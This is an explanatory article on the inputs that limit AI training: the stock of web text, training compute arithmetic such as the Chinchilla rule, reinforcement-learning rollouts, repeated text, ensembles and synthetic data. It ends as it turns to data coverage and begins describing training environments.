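# What limits AI systems today: data, computing power, processing time and faulty software

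## What does an AI system need in order to be trained and used?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly all chatbots, coding assistants and "agents" that carry out longer jobs on a computer are built around one. Developers start with a network of random numbers and use software to adjust them little by little against a very large set of examples, rather than writing out the model's rules themselves. This requires data to learn from, chips to do the arithmetic, time for steps that must happen in sequence, and code that works. A shortage of any of these can limit the result, and which one is scarce changes from one stage of the work to the next.

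Leading laboratories publish few figures on how they train their models, so the clearest examples come from developers that publish more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, in detail, including its training logs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a larger and newer model from the company Reflection AI.

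### From raw text to a trained network

Developers start with web pages, computer code and scientific papers, and remove duplicates and poor material. After cleaning, the Olmo team had 9 trillion tokens. They drew a mix of 5.9 trillion from these and trained their larger model on 5.5 trillion. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about seven words for every ten tokens.

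Pre-training, the first and longest stage for Olmo 3, uses this text without needing people to label it. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software compares the prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the network to find how each adjustable number, or parameter, contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. The average error, called the loss, falls as training goes on.

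The software processes a batch of examples together, spread over many chips, and updates the parameters once per batch rather than after every token. For the larger Olmo 3, a batch held 8 million tokens, so training on 5.5 trillion tokens took well over 600,000 updates. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so the updates must run one after another. More chips can only reduce the time per update.

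### The arithmetic of a training run

The usual measure of the work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which traces the error, costs about twice as much, so another 4. Kaplan and colleagues put the two together in a formula that *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of predicting training results, still uses in slightly more detailed form:

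training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The short formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, but this is a small share of the total unless the passages are very long.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer might have 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. No program keeps a chip at its peak speed, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A program's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) takes 40% as typical for this kind of training. At 40%, the 10,000 chips together deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the run takes 300,000 seconds, or about 3.5 days.

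Real runs lose more than this. Reflection AI reached 21% utilisation with Beam, and at that rate the example would take 6.6 days. The Olmo team did reach 41%, with each chip processing 1,960 tokens per second. At that speed their text would have needed about 32,500 chip-days, but the run took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 on 1,024, or about 40,700 chip-days. According to Ettinger and colleagues, those durations include restarts after crashes and other engineering problems that kept the run below full speed. So even a competent team, with code that worked well most of the time, used about a quarter more chip time than its measured speed would require.

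For a "mixture of experts" model like Beam, the formula should count only the parameters that are active for each token. Most of Beam's layers contain 256 separate blocks of parameters, and each token passes through only 8 of them. As a result, 23.4 billion of the model's 501.3 billion parameters are active for any one token.

### How much text for how much compute

The formula gives the cost of a run without settling how to divide the money. The same compute can train a large network on little text or a small one on a lot. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into size. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and came to another answer. They fitted the loss with

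loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of text that no model could predict. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited text. The best use of a fixed budget is the point at which a little more compute spent on either N or D would lower the loss by the same amount. Because the two exponents turn out nearly equal, that point sits at an almost constant ratio of tokens to parameters, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows in its derivation. With both exponents at 0.35, a ratio of 20 corresponds to B being about 2.85 times A, which makes the two penalties the same size.

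Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training a model named Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had been trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has since been known as the Chinchilla rule.

Under this rule, developers with more chips need more text. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, compute grows with the square of either, so four times the compute requires twice the text. The example above already has 20 tokens per parameter. With 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁴, its developer should train 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. For the same fourfold increase in compute, the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used give 2.0 to 2.1 times as much text, compared with about 1.4 times under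 the older advice. The need for text therefore grows with the square root of compute, which matters later because web text grows slowly.

GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020) and Gopher, which predate the Chinchilla rule, read only 1 to 2 tokens per parameter in training, based on the sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues list. Developers now often go far past the rule's 20 tokens per parameter because they also consider the computation needed to run a model. The rule minimizes the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, but leaves out later use. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it reads or writes, a third of what training takes. Once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it read in training, their use has taken as much computation as the training did. A developer who expects heavy use therefore does better to train a smaller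 model on far more text than the rule advises, even though this makes training less efficient.

The two documented runs both follow this pattern. The compute figures and the ratios in the table are calculations from the published numbers.

| Pre-training | Olmo 3 (larger version) | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per token | 32 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.5 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
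| Tokens per active parameter | about 170 | about 1,000 |
| Compute by the formula | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | 512, then 1,024 Nvidia H100 | 6,144 Nvidia GB300 |
| Time | about 45 days | under four weeks |
| Utilisation | 41% | 21% |

### Learning from attempts

After pre-training, a network can continue text plausibly but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on smaller, more carefully selected datasets. For the larger Olmo 3, they used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 100 billion tokens rich in long documents, then examples of good answers.

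The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a fault in a program. A grader, which may be a set of tests, an answer key or another model, scores each attempt, called a rollout. The training software then changes the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The data needed at this stage are tasks with reliable graders, and the model writes most of the text it learns from.

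A model trained on its own scored attempts, or rollouts, generates far more text than it learns from. *Divergent Paths*, a 2026 paper on stopping unpromising rollouts early, uses a method that samples 16 attempts at each task and compares their scores. If all 16 score the same, the comparison carries no information and the software discards the group. Processing a rollout token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on one takes 6, yet generation took 89% of the compute in the paper's baseline run. By those figures, the model processed about 24 tokens for each one it was trained on. Some methods also run every rollout token through a reference copy of the model, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes this step in its compute accounting.

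In decoding, a model generates an answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. At each step the chip fetches the parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so it uses less of its computing capacity. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured this effect in Olmo 3 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Rollouts, the answers a model generates during training, averaged over 10,000 tokens for the reasoning versions. Generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that used them, and the chips assigned to training stood idle around 75% of the time. In the larger reasoning model, generation accounted for 87% of the energy used in the training stages after the shared base model.

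The share of compute used for reinforcement learning depends on the developer. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as the largest use of compute. This was true of Olmo 3, for which reinforcement learning took 17% of chip-hours. For Beam, Reflection AI spent more chip time on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, running it on 10,500 chips for four weeks and collecting over 100 million rollouts. The company reports that results were still improving with added compute when the run ended.

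The formula also covers only the run that succeeds. Morrison and colleagues found that 82.2% of the 8.34 million chip-hours used to develop Olmo 3 went to testing settings, comparing data and failed runs. The share was 68.5% in pre-training and above 91% in every later stage, where developers have less theory to guide them and have to experiment. Faulty software also wastes computing time. The Olmo team spent roughly five days on its last reinforcement learning runs before release and lost at least one day to instability.

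The final stage is use. The model decodes as it did in training, but its parameters stay fixed. The user supplies the data as a question or a set of files, and the chips produce the reply token by token. A model that reasons at length before it answers produces more tokens, so it is slower and more expensive to use, even if its parameter count has not changed.

### What "limit" means

A limit can make AI development more expensive or slow it down. In the worked example, suppose a software problem halves utilisation from 40% to 20%. A developer who can rent another 10,000 chips still finishes in 3.5 days but pays twice as much. If no more chips are available, the run takes seven days, and a laboratory that has to do dozens of such runs one after another learns at half its former rate.

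A limit stops progress only if neither more money nor more time would overcome it, and this is much harder to show. The Chinchilla formula contains one possible example. If the amount of text is fixed and the network grows without end, the size penalty shrinks towards zero, but the loss never falls below E plus the penalty for limited text. This floor holds only for the same text and the same method, and new data or a better way of learning from old data would lower it. Most disputes about whether AI is about to "hit a wall" are about whether such improvements are available, and people on both sides often cite evidence of rising cost as though it showed that progress will stop.

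These limits have not stopped progress so far. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score on an index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer reasoning training. The compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

At any moment, a little more of one input would usually speed progress more than a little more of any other. That input is the binding constraint. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the training chips were idle three-quarters of the time, so buying more of them would have achieved almost nothing, while faster generation would have shortened the whole run. Schmidt and colleagues observe that relieving one constraint often creates a bottleneck elsewhere. Judging by the Olmo figures, if generation ran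 eight times faster, it would keep pace with the training step, and more training chips would then be worth buying.

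## Is training text running out, and what can replace it?

A developer who trains with more compute also needs more text, and people write text slowly. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines can find, contains about 500 trillion tokens, excluding duplicates. (The study's summary gives 500 trillion words, or about 700 trillion tokens, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty.) Counting only public archives such as Common Crawl lowers the figure to 100 trillion, and adding private data could raise it to 3,000 trillion.

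Much of this text is too poor to train on. FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, contains only about 15% of the text its makers started with. A filter that strict would leave 75 trillion of the 500 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the "effective" stock higher, at about 300 trillion, because it also counts the gain from training on good text more than once. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for that figure runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, equal to 8% of the effective stock or nearly a third of the 75 trillion.

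The stock of web text is growing much more slowly than the computing power used for pre-training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) assumes that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute quadruples. Epoch AI projects that the web will be 50% larger by 2030, which works out at about 7% a year. Researchers still rely on the 2024 estimate of the stock, which *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cited in October 2026. A new count would also have to deal with pages written by language models. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used only web pages archived before 2023 to keep most of that text out of their experiments.

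Compute is growing fourfold a year, so developers who kept to the Chinchilla rule would need twice as much text every year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text would shift the date when it runs out by only 3.3 years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. But demand may not keep doubling, because developers such as Reflection AI now put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, which uses up tasks rather than web pages.

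Good text is already scarce, even where text in general is not. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out that the Olmo team repeated selected parts of its collection even though it had more cleaned text than it needed. They add that the shortage is worse in mathematics, code and languages with few speakers online, where developers often have enough computing power to train on far more text than is available.

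Pictures and sound could add to the supply. Epoch AI estimated that, with efficient encoding, the internet's images and video would provide roughly 400 trillion tokens, and its audio another 50 to 100 trillion. Nobody knows how much of this would improve a model's language or reasoning, because there has been little research on how training on one medium affects performance in another. Most of the work on replacing text has therefore focused on reusing existing text or having models rewrite it.

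### Reading the same text again

Researchers call one complete pass over the training text an epoch. During the first few epochs, a network is still learning patterns that also hold in other text. After many epochs, it can further reduce its prediction error, or loss, by memorizing particular passages, which does not help it predict new text. In this situation, called overfitting, the network's loss on the training text keeps falling, but its loss on held-out text, which it has never seen, stops falling and then rises.

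Most work on repetition starts from a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Lovelace and colleagues explain it, the formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective text = U × [1 + r\* × (1 − e^(−r/r\*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, r the number of extra passes after the first, and r\* a constant fitted to experiments. If r\* were 10, one extra pass would be worth 0.95 of a fresh collection of the same size, ten extra passes would be worth 6.3 such collections, and no number of extra passes could be worth more than 10. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, and four became a common rule of thumb.

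When Kim and colleagues trained a network with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, its held-out loss rose after enough passes over the data. The formula can't predict this rise, because under it another pass either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff's team had also seen the loss rise, and had left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

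Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest version is

loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / (U × (1 + r))ᵝ + P × r × N / U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula's unpredictable part, size penalty and text penalty, with repeated tokens counted as if they were fresh. The last term is the penalty for overfitting. It grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large network with little text has room to store it. P sets how large this overfitting penalty is. In a more detailed version of the formula, which fits better, each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

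The penalty changes the advice to developers. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models' perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as an equivalent number of equally likely tokens.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
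| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

With this much compute and so little text, it was better to train a larger network and stop early.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. They trained networks of five sizes on fresh text as well as repeated text, so they could read off how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens then declined, and it reached one half after

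2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24 passes

where the training tokens include the repeats. That is four to five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. Overdoing it was costly. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

Chai and Xiong's results also clear up a disagreement about whether repetition harms large models more. When every network trained on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when larger networks were given proportionally more text. They also found that training on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats over the whole run.

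### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text and first tried the standard approach, tuning the number of passes over the text for networks of different sizes. Their lowest loss was 3.75, a perplexity of about 43. Making the network larger soon stopped helping, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

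Kim and colleagues first improved a setting called weight decay. At every update, the training software shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. A pattern that recurs in thousands of passages does this often, but a detail of a single passage does so rarely, so weight decay discourages memorising. Developers commonly set it at 0.1, the value used for GPT-3. With so little text, Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their larger networks was 3.2, more than 30 times as high. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together, larger networks once again did better than smaller ones, up to 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule would allow for 200 million tokens. The losses followed a smooth curve that levelled off at 3.43, which they take as the limit for an infinitely large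 network.

The second improvement was to train several networks separately on the same text and average their predictions. The networks in such an ensemble differ only in their random starting numbers and in the order of the text. Kim and colleagues borrow an explanation from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023): a passage often contains several clues to what comes next, a single network tends to learn just one of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones. Three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the 3.43 limit for one infinitely large network. The estimated limit for infinitely many networks was 3.27, provided each trained for more passes and with less weight decay than would be best for a single network. These settings make each network overfit a little, which does no harm if the networks overfit differently.

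Letting both the size and the number of networks grow without end gave the lowest limit, 3.17, a perplexity of about 24.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best run | 3.75 | 1 × |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large network | 3.43 | 2.29 × |
| Infinite ensemble of networks with 300 million parameters | 3.27 | not estimated |
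| Infinite ensemble of infinitely large networks | 3.17 | 5.17 × |

The often-quoted result that this method needs 5.17 times less text is an extrapolation, shown in the last row. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it gave the same benefit as using 3.75 times as much text.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every member has to process every token. Distillation reduces this computation by training a "student" network on the output of a "teacher", so that the student learns to reproduce much of what the teacher does. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks generate text without a prompt, then trained one 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, and that of the best ordinary network of the student's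 size was 3.57. The student's loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size.

The gains carried over to tests of knowledge and reasoning. On three simple question sets, the best ensemble outperformed the best model without the extra weight decay by 9% on average. The researchers also continued training Meta's existing 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. Stronger weight decay did not help in this experiment, which suggests that the method needs adjusting for each stage of training.

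These experiments were tiny. The larger Olmo 3 was trained on 27,500 times as much text. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the advantage stayed about the same, but they describe the fits as noisy, and even 1.6 billion tokens is far less than large models are trained on. The method also takes far more compute. Their best ensemble had five networks, each 140 times the Chinchilla size, and under their usual settings each would make 16 passes over the text. That multiplies to about 11,000 times the compute of a single Chinchilla run on the same text. Applied to 75 trillion tokens, the same recipe would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a hundred times the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. A developer with a very large collection of text would have enough compute to get only part of the gain.

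If the full factor of five did hold at that scale, it would cover a little over two years of demand that doubles every year, which would be a substantial but one-time delay.

Other groups have confirmed the main finding about weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens and cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42, mostly by increasing weight decay. They then made a second copy of each passage with random tokens hidden and trained on both copies, which makes it harder for a network to recognise a passage and recite it. This had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much unique text, but each step required more compute.

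Using 100 million tokens, Baron and colleagues found that the models recommended by earlier recipes got worse as the compute budget grew past about 10¹⁹ FLOP. One cause was that researchers had tuned weight decay on small runs and left it unchanged for large ones. Baron and colleagues instead raised it with the size of the network and the number of passes over the data, and spent part of the budget on ensembles. The loss then kept falling, from 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to under 3.20 at 10²⁰, while the earlier recipe never got below 3.35.

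### When is text the binding constraint?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, offer a way to tell which input is holding a training run back. They treat repeated and reworded text alike, as "derived" tokens that a developer makes from a fixed collection by spending compute:

loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / (U + η × U′)ᵝ

U is the number of fresh tokens, U′ is the number of derived ones, and η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one, between 0 and 1. As a developer adds derived tokens, η falls, and their total contribution, η × U′, approaches a ceiling of r\* times the original collection. Muennighoff had the same idea but treated r\* as constant. In runs with 14 million to 600 million parameters, Qin and colleagues found that r\* shrinks as the network grows and as the amount of fresh text per parameter grows.

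The formula divides training into three regimes. A run is *compute-bound* if repeated or reworded text would still lower the loss, so that the developer needs only more processing. It is *data-bound* once these derived tokens have reached their ceiling and only new text would help. It is *model-bound* when the network is too small to benefit from even unlimited new text. Since r\* shrinks as networks grow, the compute-bound regime is narrower for larger networks, and they run short of new text sooner.

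How soon repeated text loses its value is very uncertain. For a network with 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Olmo 3, and 20 unique tokens per parameter, Qin and colleagues' fitted constants give an r\* of about 0.8. This means that unlimited repetition would be worth less than one extra collection of new text of the same size. By Chai and Xiong's formula, the same network could make nine or ten passes before its repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones on average, and those passes would be worth about four extra collections. Both calculations apply a formula to a network more than 50 times larger than any in the training runs used to derive it.

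The two teams also disagree on how the value of repeated text changes as the amount of text per parameter increases. Qin and colleagues find that it falls, while Chai and Xiong find that it rises. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to method. Qin and colleagues infer the value of a repeat by working backwards from a fitted curve, and where that curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss becomes a large error in the value. When Chai and Xiong applied that method to their own runs, the trend they had measured directly disappeared. Their direct measurement seems more reliable within the range they tested, but the trend may not hold for networks a hundred times larger.

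Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose another formula, which accounts for the cost of training data. It divides the avoidable loss into three parts: too small a network, too little training and too little unique data for the network's size. They tested this split on image recognition and physical simulation as well as on text, because in many fields each training example costs money to produce. If data is free, the formula leads to the same choices as the Chinchilla rule. As data gets more expensive, it becomes better to buy less and repeat it more, so a company that pays for licensed or expert-written text should stop buying earlier than one that collects web pages.

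For any fixed collection of text, Bryant and Liu's formula also implies a best network size, beyond which the loss rises even with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues saw no such turning point once they had tuned weight decay, even at 140 times the Chinchilla size. The results are compatible because Bryant and Liu say their constants hold only for one way of training. The training method also mattered for Lovelace and colleagues, who cut their overfitting penalty by about 70% by raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0. A formula fitted to today's methods can therefore be used to estimate where those methods stop working, but not how much a model could learn from a given collection of text if it were trained differently.

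### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. There are two main kinds of synthetic text. In rephrasing, a model turns an existing document into another form, for example a web page into a list of questions and answers. In generation from scratch, a model writes new material without a source document, as Kim's ensemble did for its student.

It isn't obvious why rephrasing should help, since a rewritten page contains no new facts unless the rewriting model adds them. One possibility is that stating a fact in several ways makes it harder to memorise word for word and easier to learn. Another is that the rewriting model adds information from the large amount of other text it was trained on, and the new model learns from that. The first effect would let developers get more out of a fixed collection of text. The second works only if a model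 trained on more text is available, so it wouldn't help the developer of the best model.

Roberts and colleagues ran an experiment for each case, and in both they counted the computation used for rewriting as part of the budget. A rewriter with M parameters needs about 2M FLOP to read each token of the original and 2M to write each token of the new version. If the rewriter is as large as the new model, rewriting a token and training on it takes 10 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training on an ordinary token.

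In the first experiment, the researchers had plenty of natural text and used SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, as the rewriter. They varied the share of rewritten text from 0 to 100% in many small runs and fitted a formula for the best share. For general web text, that share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. They then trained four 22-billion-parameter networks at the larger budget, and the one with 32% rewritten text did best, with a loss within 1.1% of the forecast. They measured loss in bits per byte so that they could compare models that divide text into tokens differently. The model trained on the 32% mixture scored 0.983, compared with 1.061 for the one trained on natural text alone and 0.972 for the rewriter. It did better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with a tenth of the training compute.

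Much of this gain seems to have come from the rewriter's own training data. The loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694 on a collection of programming languages, and SmolLM2 had been trained on far more code than the natural text contained. It fell only from 0.726 to 0.716 on Wikipedia articles, and did not fall at all on one standard web collection.

The second experiment removed most of this advantage. Roberts and colleagues fixed the natural text at 5 billion tokens and trained the rewriter on those tokens alone, giving it as many parameters as the model it was meant to help. The only outside input was 1,000 rewritten documents from a stronger model, used as examples for the rewriter. Networks trained on repeated natural text began to overfit after three passes. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, a mixture that included rewritten text reached a lower loss than the best run on natural text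 alone. The best share of rewritten text rose with the compute budget, from 13% when the budget equaled three passes to 71% when it equaled 24. Rewriting therefore seems to get more out of the same text, at least at this scale. It helped less with answering factual questions, where training on natural text alone gave better results until the compute budget exceeded six passes.

Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their runs, rewording beat plain repetition only for small networks, and they expect, by extrapolation, that it stops helping at around 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues cite their own 22-billion-parameter network as evidence against this. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because their rewriter had been trained on a lot of text and they had no shortage of natural text, whereas Qin and colleagues were testing what rewording adds when fresh text has run out.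 The 3-billion-parameter result is a fairer test, but that network is smaller than the disputed size.

The share of synthetic text also matters. In a 2025 study summarised by Roberts and colleagues, Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, and training on rephrased text alone worked less well than training on natural text. The model that rephrases the text need not be large. Roberts and colleagues also report a 2025 study in which Maini and colleagues found little further benefit from using models with more than about 3 billion parameters for rephrasing.

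The main difficulty with text that a model writes from scratch is quality control. Epoch AI was optimistic because, it argued, checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A developer can generate many solutions to a programming problem, run tests on each and keep the ones that pass. On this basis, Epoch AI roughly estimated that producing good enough synthetic text for a new model would take about as much compute as training the model, doubling the total. It called the estimate very speculative and left synthetic data out of its forecast. The reasoning works best for mathematics and code, where a program can do the checking, because there is no equivalent test for an essay or a history of a small town.

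### Does training on model output make models worse?

Model collapse is the gradual decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. A model's output contains slightly fewer rare words, unusual opinions and obscure facts than the text it learned from, because a sample often misses rare things. A second model that learns only from this output never encounters what is missing, and its own output leaves out a little more. The second model also learns the first model's errors and adds its own. Kim and colleagues cite several papers that report this decline, including those by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and Dohmatob and colleagues (2024).

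In one experiment, however, Kim and colleagues trained a student network on its teacher's output mixed with the original text. The student had exactly the same size and design as the teacher, a single network with 300 million parameters, yet it clearly outperformed the teacher and about matched the 3.43 limit for an infinitely large network. The researchers credit the mixing with preventing collapse, and they suggest that the student in effect combines two networks, the teacher and the student's own new random starting point.

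Roberts and colleagues found the same pattern with rewritten text, where their models regularly did better than the models that had generated it. They also found that a large share of general web text should remain natural. In their formula, the best share of rewrites levels off at 32% on a broad test of web text and at 77% on question answering, however much compute is available. But for mathematics and code, the best share reached 100%, which again probably reflects SmolLM2's training data.

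On this evidence, a developer who keeps the original text and adds a controlled amount of synthetic text has little reason to fear collapse. The case for collapse is stronger when each model's training replaces the human text with the previous model's output, but a developer can choose not to do that. Unlabelled model output on the web is harder to avoid. Roberts and colleagues' cut-off at 2023 works for an experiment, but a commercial developer can't use it without giving up several years of news, science and software. The positive results above also all cover a single step from one model to the next, so they don't show whether small losses would add up over five or ten generations, each trained partly on text from the last.

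### From small experiments to large models

These experiments were much smaller in scale than current models. The figures below show the largest network and the largest amount of unique text in each set of runs, though the two did not always come from the same run.

| Experiments | Parameters | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and colleagues | 398 million | 400 million |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
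| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Roberts and colleagues, fixed text | 3 billion | 5 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 6 billion |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 billion |

Beam is far outside this range in both respects. Large laboratories may have run bigger tests, but they rarely publish such results.

No one has publicly tested, at anything like Beam's scale, whether strong weight decay still helps when a network has hundreds of tokens per parameter. Most of the benefit so far came in networks with more parameters than tokens, where overfitting is worst, whereas current models have far more tokens than parameters. It is also untested at that scale whether the methods' gains combine. An ensemble, hidden tokens and rewritten text all work against memorising, so a developer who uses all three may gain much less than the separate factors suggest.

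The third is whether a lower pre-training loss still matters after reinforcement learning. Qin and colleagues found that the loss predicted scores on ordinary tests equally well whether the text was repeated, reworded or fresh, but their models had no training after pre-training. A network trained on the same trillion tokens ten times might have less variety to draw on when it attempts a hard problem, and the average loss might not show this difference.

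A well-funded company could test repetition directly. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on sixteen passes over 1 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to what Reflection AI used to pre-train Beam. Tuning would be the expensive part. Kim and colleagues had to search for the right weight decay, learning rate and number of passes at every size, and a company could hardly afford a dozen runs this large to do the same. It would have to rely on formulas like those of Baron and colleagues, who have checked theirs on runs up to 16 times larger than the ones used to fit them. This model would have 80 times as many parameters as their largest network and use 2,500 times as much text.

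## Which skills lack training tasks, and can the graders be trusted?

Repeating and rewriting existing text gets more out of it, but can't teach a skill that the text never shows. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, divides data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity is how much data there is of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles or programming tasks of a given difficulty. Quality is how skilled the performance in the data is, which a developer can raise by throwing out poor solutions or paying experts for good ones. Coverage is which skills appear in the data.

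Even a large dataset can leave out what a network needs to learn. A developer may have a huge number of finished financial models in Excel. The files contain formulas and results, but they don't show which figures the analyst looked up first, which assumptions she tried and dropped, or how she noticed that a total was wrong. A network trained on them learns what a finished model looks like but gets no examples of someone building one, and another million such files wouldn't add any. Forethought sees a similar gap in AI research, where code is abundant but little data shows how a good researcher decides what is worth trying.

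One remedy is to pay experts to show their work. OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers writing prompts and building financial models for its systems, according to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). Training on such demonstrations works much like pre-training, in that the software adjusts the network to predict each next step the expert took. One good record of a task is enough to train on, and no grader is needed. But a model that only imitates has no examples better than the expert's own work to learn from.

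Collecting demonstrations for a whole occupation would be a large but finite job. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their screens and surroundings for four months would supply about 300 years of experience in their job. If a typical task takes an hour, that is roughly 640,000 recorded tasks. The calculation assumes that workers and employers cooperate.

### A training environment, step by step

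Reinforcement learning can fill a gap in coverage without needing a record of how an expert works. The developer builds an environment, the software in which a model attempts a task. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them, give a copy of Excel as an example.

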